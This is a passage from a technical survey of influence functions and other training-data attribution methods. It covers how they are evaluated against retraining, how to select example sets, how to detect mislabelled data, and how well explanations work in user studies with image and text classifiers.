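Two training runs on identical data usually give slightly different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. This difference can easily be larger than the effect of removing one training photograph. Suppose removing a photograph raises a test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. To reduce the standard error of the estimated effect to 0.0005, half the effect itself, a researcher would need 20,000 runs with the photograph and 20,000 without it.

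Noise of this kind lowers the correlation even for a perfect method. If the noise in the measured effects is $r$ times as large as the real variation between training points, the highest Pearson correlation to expect is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

which is 0.71 for $r = 1$ and 0.32 for $r = 3$. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poor reference, whereas noise is an unlikely explanation for a correlation as high as Koh and Liang's 0.86.

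Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For two test images, they took the 50 training images with the most estimated influence and retrained a ResNet-50 without each one in turn. The correlations between the influence scores and the retraining results were below 0.15. But when they trained the original network for the same extra time on all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. These changes could easily be larger than the effect of removing one training image, so the low correlations are very weak evidence about influence functions.

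Noise cannot explain all the failures. Basu and colleagues trained the small iris networks to convergence using the full dataset at every step, which removed any randomness from data order, and they retrained from the same weights. Without weight decay, the correlation was still only 0.51. However, that network's Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping, and the formula was arguably again estimating something other than plain retraining.

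### Groups of training points

Basu and colleagues suggested measuring the effects of groups, which are easier to distinguish from the noise. But the usual estimate, the sum of the members' scores, becomes less accurate as the group grows. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) corrects this estimate in two ways. When a fraction $p$ of the data is removed, it divides the sum by $1-p$, because each remaining point then carries more weight. It also adds a term for groups whose curvature differs from that of the whole dataset.

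For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the summed estimate for removing 3 and 10 was a fall of 1.25 in the mean, but the true fall is 2.5. Here $p$ is one half, so the first correction doubles the estimate and makes it exact. The second correction is zero because every point has the same curvature.

Tests of logistic regression on handwritten digits removed between 1.6% and 60% of the training images. With half the images removed, correcting the summed influence scores raised their correlation with retraining by more than 55%. The corrections helped less with small random groups, but they did help with small groups of images from a single class, which pull the model in one direction. In a network with two hidden layers, both the plain and corrected sums underestimated the effects of removing images, and neither correlated significantly with retraining.

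Rubinstein and Hopkins explain mathematically why a Newton step, which recomputes the curvature without the removed points, does better than an influence function on groups. Their error rates for removing one point from a logistic regression, with $d$ normally distributed features and $n$ training points, extend to groups. For $k$ random points, the typical error in the weights scales as

$$\frac{kd}{n^2} \ \text{ for the Newton step,} \qquad \frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2} \ \text{ for the influence function,}$$

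apart from logarithmic factors. Dividing one by the other gives $\sqrt{k/d} + \sqrt{d/k}$. With 512 features and eight removed points, the influence function's error is roughly eight times as large, up to a constant. Its disadvantage is smallest when $k$ is close to $d$, and grows again for larger random groups.

The proof requires $k$ and $d$ to be far below $\sqrt{n}$. In experiments outside that range, the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence function, especially when many points were removed. These experiments used 65,536 artificial points with 512 features, and film reviews represented by embeddings from a fixed language model.

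Because influence functions require much less computation than Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins also propose a compromise. They correct each point's estimate for that point's own curvature, add up the results, and multiply by $n/(n-k)$. This method was about as accurate as the Newton step in both experiments. For classifiers, these results apply most directly to a final layer trained on fixed embeddings. Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge that significant questions remain about full neural networks.

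### Errors in methods that follow training

Methods that follow the training path do not assume convergence, so they avoid one of the gaps that Bae and colleagues identified. Deng and colleagues tested these methods against the change in final loss when they removed a training point from a single step and kept every other step the same. This reference has unusually little noise, only small numerical differences, because both runs have the same starting weights and data order.

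They trained two digit classifiers with the AdamW optimiser. The table gives the Spearman correlation for a formula that assumes plain gradient steps and for their version, which accounts for AdamW.

| Network | Step size | Plain gradient formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
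| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

At a step size of 0.001, a common default, even the better formula is nearly useless for ranking training points across the whole run. Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error came from treating each step's effect as linear, and these errors build up as training continues. Randomness in retraining cannot explain the poor rankings.

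However, for points used just before the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three step sizes. Deng and colleagues also derive a warning signal that estimates the error for each training point from quantities recorded during the original run, so it needs no retraining. Its correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89 on the digit classifiers.

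### Withholding data with a known property

Sindlinger and colleagues create a situation in which they know which data taught a model something, then check whether influence functions find that data. They used language models, which learn to predict the next word, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and filtered out every sentence that appeared to contain it. They trained one model on all the text and another on the filtered text. They then tested both models on choosing between a correct sentence and a minimally different wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on those items.

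Next they scored each of five million sampled training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the wrong one, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. The results below are for the largest model and the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
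| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | 35% |

In a separate model trained on Wikipedia, the figure for facts was 26%. K-FAC was the best method for grammar, and a method with no curvature correction was consistently the worst. A simple search for matching words found reflexives 100% of the time and did as well as the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on the other properties.

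A low share may be correct, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Many of the other top sentences were related to the test item, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. A concurrent study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite supports this reading, because removing influential sentences that lacked the target construction hurt accuracy more than removing random ones. The evidence on facts is weaker. Filtering cut accuracy by less than four percentage points, so few facts were suitable for the test, and most of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names involved. The study also used only one training run for each setting.

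The same design would work for image classifiers, though the percentages do not transfer because the data, outputs and training are different. A researcher could withhold every photograph of a young robin from training, retrain, and keep the test photographs that only the full classifier gets right. The influence scores for those test photographs should then pick out the young robins in the full training set. Subtracting the influence on the "wood thrush" score from the influence on the "robin" score would correspond to comparing the correct and wrong sentences. That comparison was essential for reflexives and words like "anymore", where influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough. The word-matching result also suggests including a nearest-embedding search as a baseline, since it might find the young robins just as well without estimating influence.

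## Choosing which few examples to show

An influence score ranks all the photographs in a training set, perhaps 50,000 of them, but a person will look at only three to five. Showing the highest-ranked photographs can make a poor explanation, even when every score is correct.

### What comes top

*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Only 2,279 different training images were selected, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.43. A second classifier, which predicted the language of surnames, correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top six training examples for this prediction were Russian names such as "Jugai" and "Nasikan", all of which the model had misclassified as Japanese.

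In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) also found that badly fitted points dominated the top of the ranking for a classifier of dogs and fish. The images that recurred most often in explanations from influence functions, TracIn and datamodels usually had a high loss, and some were hard for a person to classify. These images help someone debug the model but explain little about any one prediction.

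The top items can also duplicate one another. In an example from *AIDE*, the four most influential training messages for a spam message were so alike that a reader would learn little more from all four than from one. The top item may also belong to a different class than the model predicted, which looks like a mistake.

### Three minimum requirements

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) devised tests for relevance metrics, which score how relevant a training point is to a test case. They compared 14 metrics on image, text and tabular data, using logistic regression and neural networks.

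The *model randomisation test* uses a metric to rank the training set twice, once with the trained model and once with an untrained copy that has random weights. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the metric depends little on what the model learned. Distance between raw inputs doesn't use the model at all, so it always fails, with a correlation of 1. Distance across all hidden layers also failed, with a correlation of 0.79 for a digit classifier. All the gradient-based metrics passed, but passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a metric that turned the weights into random numbers would pass too.

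The *identical class test* checks whether the top training example has the class that the model predicted. For the *identical subclass test*, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two, A and B, and trained a model on these two classes. If the model correctly puts a cat in class A, the top training example should be another cat, even if A also contains frogs. The table gives average success rates. RelatIF is a corrected influence score, explained below.

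| Relevance metric | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Product of loss gradients | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| RelatIF | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions' scores varied widely around their average. They scored 86% with logistic regression on a set of questions, but 9% and 10% with convolutional networks on digits and CIFAR-10, which is no better than picking one of ten classes at random. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, which never scored below 97%, though its lead is much smaller on subclasses.

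### Why normalising the gradients helps

The product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as their directions:

$$\langle g_{\text{test}}, g_i \rangle = \lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert \, \lVert g_i \rVert \, \cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_i).$$

For a given test case, the length of the test gradient is the same for every training point, so a training point can rank first because its own gradient is very long, even if it points in almost the wrong direction. The same is true of influence functions once each gradient has been multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that these metrics selected only the few images with extreme lengths. Using the cosine removes length from the comparison.

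It also favours examples with the predicted label. In a classifier with one layer of weights, the gradient for an item is its embedding $x$ multiplied by its residual $r$, the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. The cosine then splits in two:

$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

The model gave the young robin probabilities of 0.70 for "robin", 0.25 for "wood thrush" and 0.05 for "other". If we take the predicted class as its label, its residual is $(-0.30, 0.25, 0.05)$. Suppose two training photographs have embeddings equally similar to the young robin's. One is a robin that the model classifies confidently. The other is a hermit thrush, another spotted bird, which belongs in "other" but the model classifies as a wood thrush.

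| Training photograph | Predicted probabilities | Residual | Product with the young robin's residual | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.93 |
| Hermit thrush | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.80, −0.90 | 0.125 | 0.26 |

The hermit thrush scores 14 times as high as the robin on the product, but the robin scores much higher on the cosine. The residual cosine can be negative only when two items have different labels, because residuals for the same label have their only negative entry in the same position. Residuals alone did no better than chance on subclasses, however, so the rest of the gradient matters too.

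### Plausible examples and influential ones

Training on the hermit thrush teaches the model that a spotted breast need not mean "wood thrush". This lowers the wood thrush score for the young robin and makes "robin" more likely, so the hermit thrush is not a mistake, even though the identical class test would count it as a failure.

Hanawa and colleagues present the two class tests as tests of plausibility. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make errors, and argue that people will ignore an accurate model if its explanations look illogical. This is a reason to show examples of the predicted class, but not evidence that those examples affected the prediction. The gradient cosine also has a built-in advantage, because the test gradient depends on the predicted class. If the prediction is "robin", a search restricted to photographs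 labelled "robin" would score 100% whatever the classifier had learned.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a method's results on the class test can differ from its results on other tests. On handwritten digits, influence functions scored 11% on the class test but 0.991 for ranking deliberately mislabelled images near the top, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A similarity score that divides by the length of the training gradient scored 98% on the class test but only 0.030 on the ranking test. On CIFAR-10, however, influence functions did well on both tests, with 84% and 0.907.

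A further test supports the normalised score. Yolcu and colleagues altered some training images of one digit in a fixed way, so that the network learned to associate the alteration with that digit. They then altered test images of other digits in the same way and kept those that the network misclassified as a result. For these images, the top training example should be one of the altered ones. The normalised score ranked an altered image first in 98% of cases, while influence functions, which used only the final layer, never did. The plausible-looking metric was also the more faithful one here, so a high score on the class test does not show whether a metric is faithful.

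### RelatIF: limiting the global effect

Barshan and colleagues keep the influence function but penalise training points that change the whole model. Let $I_i$ be the influence of training point $i$ on the test loss. Giving the point extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the test loss by about $|I_i|\,\epsilon$ and moves the model's weights a distance of $\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert\, \epsilon$. If the weights may move by at most $\delta$, the largest possible change in the test loss is

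$$\delta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\lVert H^{-1} g_i \rVert}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every point, RelatIF ranks points by the fraction. An outlier with an influence of 3 that moves the weights by 10 scores 0.3, and a similar young robin with an influence of 1 that moves them by 1 scores 1. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its weights, and divides by $\sqrt{I_{i,i}}$, where $I_{i,i}$ is the point's influence on itself. Both versions are equivalent to ranking points by a cosine.

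Across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, RelatIF ranked about 8,300 different training images first, with an average probability of about 0.92. For the name "Vasyukov", its examples were Russian names ending in "kov", such as "Gasyukov".

For each of 100 test images, Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked training example. Removing the example chosen by influence functions raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for RelatIF and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The first two figures are within each other's margin of error, but removing RelatIF's choice moved the weights only a tenth as far as removing the one chosen by influence functions. In this simple model, then, RelatIF found examples that were specific to the test image and still had a real effect on its loss.

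RelatIF is less dependable elsewhere. In experiments by Hanawa and colleagues, it passed the identical class test only 12% of the time with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The plain product of gradients scored 71% on the same network, so the inverse Hessian, or the approximation used for it, probably caused RelatIF's low score.

RelatIF can also hide outliers that matter. In an experiment that Nematov and colleagues and *AIDE* both report, the researchers added 110 French messages to an English spam dataset, labelling 88 "spam" and 22 "not spam". The classifier learned to treat French as a sign of spam. For a French test message, the helpful examples should be French messages labelled "spam", and the harmful ones should be French messages labelled "not spam". With influence functions, 93% of the helpful examples and 91% of the harmful ones fit this description, compared with 59% and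 25% with RelatIF. The conflicting labels gave the French messages a high loss, so RelatIF ranked them lower.

### AIDE: examples for and against

*AIDE* first sorts the strongly influential training points by whether they help or harm the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. It then keeps outliers if they resemble the case being explained.

| Group | Influence | Label | Example for the young robin |
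|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Helpful | Same | Another spotted young robin |
| Support by contrast | Helpful | Different | The hermit thrush |
| Oppose | Harmful | Different | A wood thrush that looks like a robin |
| Oppose by contrast | Harmful | Same | A robin that makes the model rely on features this bird lacks |

The hermit thrush, a failure in the identical class test, now has a place where its different label makes sense.

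Within each group, AIDE picks a small set $E$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \big(\alpha |I_i| + \beta P_i\big) + \gamma D(E),$$

where $P_i$ is the similarity between training point $i$ and the test case, and $D(E)$ is 1 minus the average similarity between members of the set. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so similarity to the test case carries four times the weight of influence.

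AIDE chooses which groups to show based on the user's purpose. To explain a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups, which indicate where the model separates the classes. For an ambiguous case, it shows "support" and "oppose" as the best evidence for each answer. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups. The user has to know, or guess, which of these situations applies.

For the French messages, AIDE scored 99% and 90%. It scored much higher than plain influence functions for only one of the three labelling rules, a rule about short messages with a question mark. French messages also resemble one another, which favours any method that rewards similarity. All 33 volunteers in a survey agreed that the contrasting examples improved their understanding, but they did not see explanations from any other method.

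### Judging the set as a whole

*DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) avoids duplicates by scoring a set of points on their total influence minus a penalty for similarity between them. Suppose three photographs have influences of 10, 9.5 and 7. The first two are near copies with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. With a penalty of 5 times the similarity, the two copies score $19.5 - 4.5 = 15$, while the first and third photographs score $17 - 0.5 = 16.5$. On images of clothing, giving up 10% of the total influence increased diversity by 50%. The method has no specific safeguard against outliers and can return a varied set of them. One participant in a small study complained that diverse examples could be conflicting and hard to compare.

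Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, published in January 2026, propose a selection relevance score for small sets. It measures how well a mixture of the selected examples' gradients $g_i$ reproduces the test gradient $g$:

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \sum_i t_i g_i \rVert^2}, \qquad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i t_i = 1,$$

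where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over test cases. The unit is the decibel (dB). A score of 0 dB is what an all-zero guess would get, and higher is better. Near copies add little to a set's score, because their gradients cover the same direction.

One study tested sets of ten training documents for three language models with up to about a billion weights. The ten most influential documents scored −22.9 dB with one influence method and −22.3 dB with another. Ten random documents scored −2.6 dB, and the ten *least* influential scored −0.1 dB. Choosing from the top 100 to cover their variety raised the scores by only two or three decibels. A plain search for documents that shared words with the test case reached 22.2 dB.

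The score depends heavily on gradient length, so this result is weaker evidence against top-ranked selection than it looks. Suppose the test gradient is $(1, 0)$ and every selected example has the gradient $(10, 0)$, which is exactly the right direction. The weights must sum to 1, so every mixture is also $(10, 0)$, and the score is −19 dB. Examples with the irrelevant gradient $(0, 0.01)$ would score better, at almost exactly 0 dB. A score of −22.9 dB is possible only if the mixtures are typically more than ten times as long as the test gradients. However, Schoenegger and Roth report that dropping the sum-to-one rule made little difference to the rankings in preliminary trials, so length may not be the whole explanation.

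They also checked the score by training each model for one more step on the selected documents, to see whether its original answer became more likely than after a step on random documents. Across all sets, the correlation with the score was only 0.09. Among sets above 0 dB it was 0.58 overall, but it was positive for sets found by word search and negative for both influence methods, in all three models. The score is therefore a doubtful guide to choosing among influential examples, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that relevance in this sense does not guarantee faithfulness.

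## Using training examples to find faults in data and models

A developer who finds a mislabelled training photograph can correct the label and retrain, so the odd items that explanation methods try to filter out may be the most useful ones for debugging. Most published demonstrations use faults that researchers planted, because otherwise they would not know every fault. There is much less evidence about faults that arose naturally.

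### Two models with the same right answer

Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, both on 900 images of each animal. Both correctly classified a test image of a clownfish as a fish. For the support vector machine, which compared pixels, the two most helpful training images resembled the test image only superficially. For the classifier that used a neural network's embeddings, Koh and Liang judged that the most helpful images reflected the distinctive features of clownfish.

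A developer might then expect the first model to fail on a clownfish photographed in an unfamiliar position. The model's correct answer here gives no reason to suspect this. But this interpretation relies on two pictures per model for a single test image, so the developer could confirm it only by testing on new photographs.

### Errors that came from four patients' records

Koh and Liang also trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, using 127 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

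Developers often look for such faults in a model's coefficients, the weights on its features. Here the coefficient for being a child did not stand out, because 14 other features had larger ones. The influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the fault much more clearly. Each of the four children's records was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The records of the three children who had returned made the prediction worse, and the fourth child's record improved it.

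A coefficient shows the size of a feature's effect but not how many records determine it. Only four records affected the weight for being a child, so the training loss was nearly flat in that direction and the inverse Hessian magnified their influence. Ranking the records by training loss would probably have missed the three returning children, because the model fitted them well.

Real debugging is harder than this, because Koh and Liang already knew that age was the problem and chose to explain a prediction for a child. A developer who suspected the age group could have just counted the readmissions in it. Influence scores would help more if the developer had a list of mistakes but no idea what caused them.

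### Finding wrong labels by self-influence

Searching a whole dataset for wrong labels requires a score that does not depend on any particular test case. Koh and Liang used self-influence, the estimated rise in the loss on a training point if that same point were removed. For logistic regression it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,(1-p)^2\; x^\top H^{-1} x,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the point's recorded label. The training loss, $-\ln p$, depends on $p$ alone. Suppose one email has $p = 0.2$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x = 5$, and another has $p = 0.4$ and $x^\top H^{-1}x = 20$. The first has the higher loss, 1.61 against 0.92, but the second has the higher self-influence, 7.2 against 3.2 (leaving out the $1/n$).

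The last factor is large for an email with unusual words, because few other emails constrain the weights on those words. The model can then partly fit a wrong label, which lowers the loss and makes the error harder to spot. Self-influence corrects for this by estimating the loss without the email. But an unusual email with a correct label also moves up the list.

Koh and Liang tested the idea on 4,147 training emails, after flipping a random 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels. They simulated a person who checked the emails in a set order and corrected any flipped labels. Over 40 repeats, ordering the emails by self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss, and both did better than a random order.

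Later tests often leave out the comparison with loss. Bae and colleagues used self-influence to find mislabelled digits, but compared it only with random checking. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports better detection of wrong labels than earlier influence methods, the only competitors it names. A developer with a small set of clean data can also rank training points by how much they harm predictions on that set and have people re-examine the most harmful ones, as *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) describes.

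### Cheaper ways to find wrong labels

Several tools look for wrong labels without using gradients or Hessians. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) names area under the margin and confident learning as two prominent ones.

*LEMoN* (2024) describes *area under the margin* as the model's probability for an item's recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label, averaged over passes through the data during training. Suppose the margins for the wood thrush labelled "robin" are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.4 after three passes, because the model first learns from the other thrushes and only later memorises the exception. The final margin is positive, but the average is −0.13, which still indicates the error.

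*Confident learning* splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other parts, so no item influences its own prediction. It uses these predictions to estimate how often items of each true class carry each recorded label, and flags the items whose recorded labels are probably wrong.

An even simpler check is to compare an item's label with those of its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that items with similar features usually belong to the same class. SimiFeat, one of the methods in the *AQuA* (2023) benchmark, does this without training a classifier on the data.

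George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. They tested ten detectors, including self-influence, representer values, TracIn, training loss, area under the margin and confident learning, on 19 text and table datasets, training about three million linear models and boosted trees. In one setting, they gave 30% of items a random label. In the other, the labels came from imperfect automatic rules, such as one that assigns a class when a certain word appears. Errors from such rules follow patterns that a model can learn, so they are harder to detect.

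Correcting the 10% of labels that a detector rated least reliable usually improved the final classifier more than correcting a random 10%. No detector was clearly best, but AGRA was the most consistent. It computes the cosine between an item's loss gradient and the average gradient of a batch of other items, and flags items whose gradients point in an unusual direction. It does not require an inverse Hessian.

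The benchmark also weakens the evidence from the spam experiment, because a detector's results on random errors did not predict its results on errors from rules. Koh and Liang flipped labels at random and used a simple model that suits influence functions, so their ranking of self-influence above loss may not hold elsewhere. Loss or margins are a sensible first check of a dataset, because ordinary training produces them anyway. Influence functions can also link a particular mistake to particular training points, as in the hospital example.

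Deleting flagged items automatically is riskier than having a person check them. George and colleagues found that automatic deletion usually helped if they chose the cut-off using clean data. When they used data with the same errors, the cut-off was usually zero and the result was no better than deleting nothing. The detectors also tended to remove more items from smaller classes, which are harder to learn. In a bird dataset, that could mean deleting correctly labelled photographs of rare species.

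George and colleagues also ran TracIn on two image datasets without planting any errors. The most suspicious images included a windsurfer labelled "ship", a close-up of the front of a truck, drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a coyote sitting in a bus. Most of these are unusual pictures rather than clear labelling mistakes. The incompletely labelled photographs that led Yeh and colleagues' classifier to mistake antelopes for deer are a better example of a real fault.

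### Showing annotators two labels that conflict

*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) presents CINCER, a method for data that arrives one item at a time. CINCER shows the annotator each suspicious item beside a training item that conflicts with it, because a list of suspicious items alone doesn't explain why the model flagged them.

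1. CINCER subtracts the model's probability for the new item's label from its probability for the class it predicts. If the difference is below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), it accepts the label.
2. Otherwise, it looks among training items labelled with the predicted class. It picks the one whose removal would most raise the probability of the new item's label, according to an influence function.
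3. The annotator sees both items and can relabel either or both, and the model retrains.

Suppose a new photograph of a young robin is correctly labelled, but the model predicts "wood thrush". The conflicting training example might be another young robin that a volunteer mislabelled "wood thrush". An annotator who saw only the new photograph would confirm its label and leave the old mistake uncorrected.

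Teso and colleagues found that ordinary influence functions gave unstable rankings. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative, and used only the last layer.

In tests on five datasets with 20% of the labels randomly corrupted, CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more items than two variants, one that showed only the suspicious item and one that deleted the conflicting item instead of relabelling it. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, while the other methods found about 50% with a similar number of questions. Only about 5% of CINCER's questions involved two correct labels.

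Teso and colleagues also tried using the nearest neighbour as the conflicting item. On census data this cleaned just as many labels but produced a worse classifier, which suggests that the influence function found errors that mattered more. The annotator was simulated and always gave the right label, so the experiments don't show whether a second picture helps a real person decide. The labels were also corrupted at random, which is again the easier kind of error.

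### Shortcuts in text classifiers

A model can learn a faulty rule even from correctly labelled data. In natural language inference, a classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another. In a common training set called MNLI, pairs that share many words are often labelled "entailment", so a model can score well by counting shared words. Researchers can detect this shortcut with a diagnostic set called HANS, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but only half of the pairs are entailments.

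Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI. It correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs had nothing to do with active and passive verbs. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", and another paired a sentence with itself. The sentences in each pair shared words, so the model may have reached the correct answer through word overlap rather than grammar. Highlighting important words, a more common kind of explanation, would not easily reveal a relationship between two sentences.

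To measure the pattern, Han and colleagues fitted a curve for each test pair,

$$\text{word overlap} = a I^2 + b I + c,$$

where $I$ is a training pair's influence. A large positive $a$ means that overlap is high among both the most helpful and the most harmful training pairs. The average $a$ was about 0.0033 for HANS pairs but only 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, so the shortcut seemed to matter much less on ordinary text. When they added "not" to the second sentence of some HANS pairs, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053. The coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, which suggests that the two cues compete.

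Han and colleagues knew what to look for because other researchers had already proposed this fault, though nobody had planted it. The coefficient was also practically the same whether the model answered "entailment" or rejected it, although only the first answer follows the shortcut. They conclude that the model detected the overlap in both cases. A simpler possibility is that training pairs get more influence when they resemble the test pair, and every HANS pair has complete overlap. Han and colleagues call such a pattern necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model used a shortcut.

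The influence scores did reflect a real effect on the model. Retraining without the 10% of pairs that most supported a prediction cut the model's confidence by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% barely changed it. But scoring the training pairs for one test pair took about ten minutes on a graphics card, even after Han and colleagues had reduced the training set from 393,000 pairs to 10,000.

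A developer who suspects a shortcut can also compare groups of influential examples. *Intent-Aware Example-Based Explainability* (Nematov, 2024) describes a model that associates snow with wolves and calls a dog in the snow a wolf. Snow should appear in the helpful training images labelled "wolf" but not in the helpful ones labelled "dog". The harmful images of dogs should also show snow, because they weaken the model's association between snow and wolves.

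### What developers want from these tools

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and autonomous driving. None was familiar with training data attribution. The six model developers spent much of their time on data, and one thought an attribution tool could save time by pointing out faulty data.

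They described a wider range of problems than most experiments cover. Only two people mentioned wrong labels. Missing values or missing labels were more common, and others described outdated records, dates that software had read as whole numbers, and data that had changed since training. Attribution methods can rank only existing training points, so they cannot directly identify missing ones. In the hospital example, the influence of the four remaining children was only an indirect clue to the 20 deleted records.

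In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) followed the interviews with a survey of 31 developers. Each developer used a mock debugging tool to try to diagnose one mistake by a bird classifier and one by a credit-scoring model. They could choose how many training examples to see, from one to ten, and whether "relevant" referred to the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight.

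In 64% of the answers, developers chose ten examples, the most the tool allowed. Nobody chose fewer than three, so nobody asked for the leave-one-out effect of a single point. Developers wanted enough examples to check their theory of what had gone wrong, though some also wanted to keep the number manageable. They chose extra weight 39% of the time, removal 38% and a changed label 23%. Their written answers often linked the choice to a suspected cause. For instance, someone who thought the data lacked variety would want to add examples, not remove them.

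Neither study measured whether attribution helps developers find more faults or find them faster. The survey recorded which settings people preferred, and some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most.

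## Whether examples help people understand and predict a classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, or at least tell when it is likely to be wrong. Some experiments test this. Others ask people how well they think they understand the classifier, which often makes their understanding look better than a test would.

### Sorting photographs from a few examples

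In a pilot study, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested whether MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms help people recognise groups of animals. According to the text reproduced by Jitkrittum, each question showed six related groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph from one of them. Participants had to pick the right group, and guessing would have given 17% accuracy. Each participant saw the groups presented in four ways.

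| Images shown for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random sample | 55% | 1.31 |
| All 100 images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of images, so the advantage of prototypes over random samples did not come from the number shown. Adding criticisms seemed to raise accuracy further, though people took longer than with prototypes alone.

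But only four people took part, and each answered 18 questions that counted. If the four conditions came up equally often, each percentage is based on about 18 answers, and the top two differ by about two answers. There was also no classifier to predict, because the groups were species that people had labelled. Participants who did well had learned to recognise a kit fox, but the study didn't test whether they could predict when a model would mistake one for a red fox.

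### Predicting a network's answers

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked people to predict the classifications of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each photograph, participants chose which of two categories they thought the network had picked, and they got no feedback. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, so someone who recognised every object and assumed that the network did too would have scored 33%.

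A control group of 76 people saw the photograph and the names of the categories. Another 66 people also saw four training images, two from each category, and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to the network. To choose the training images, Yang and colleagues simulated a learner with a modified copy of the network that classifies photographs on the basis of a few examples. If $y^*$ is the real network's answer for photograph $x^*$, the probability of choosing a set of examples $E$ was

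$$P(E) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(y^* \mid x^*, E),$$

which favours examples that lead the simulated learner to the network's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

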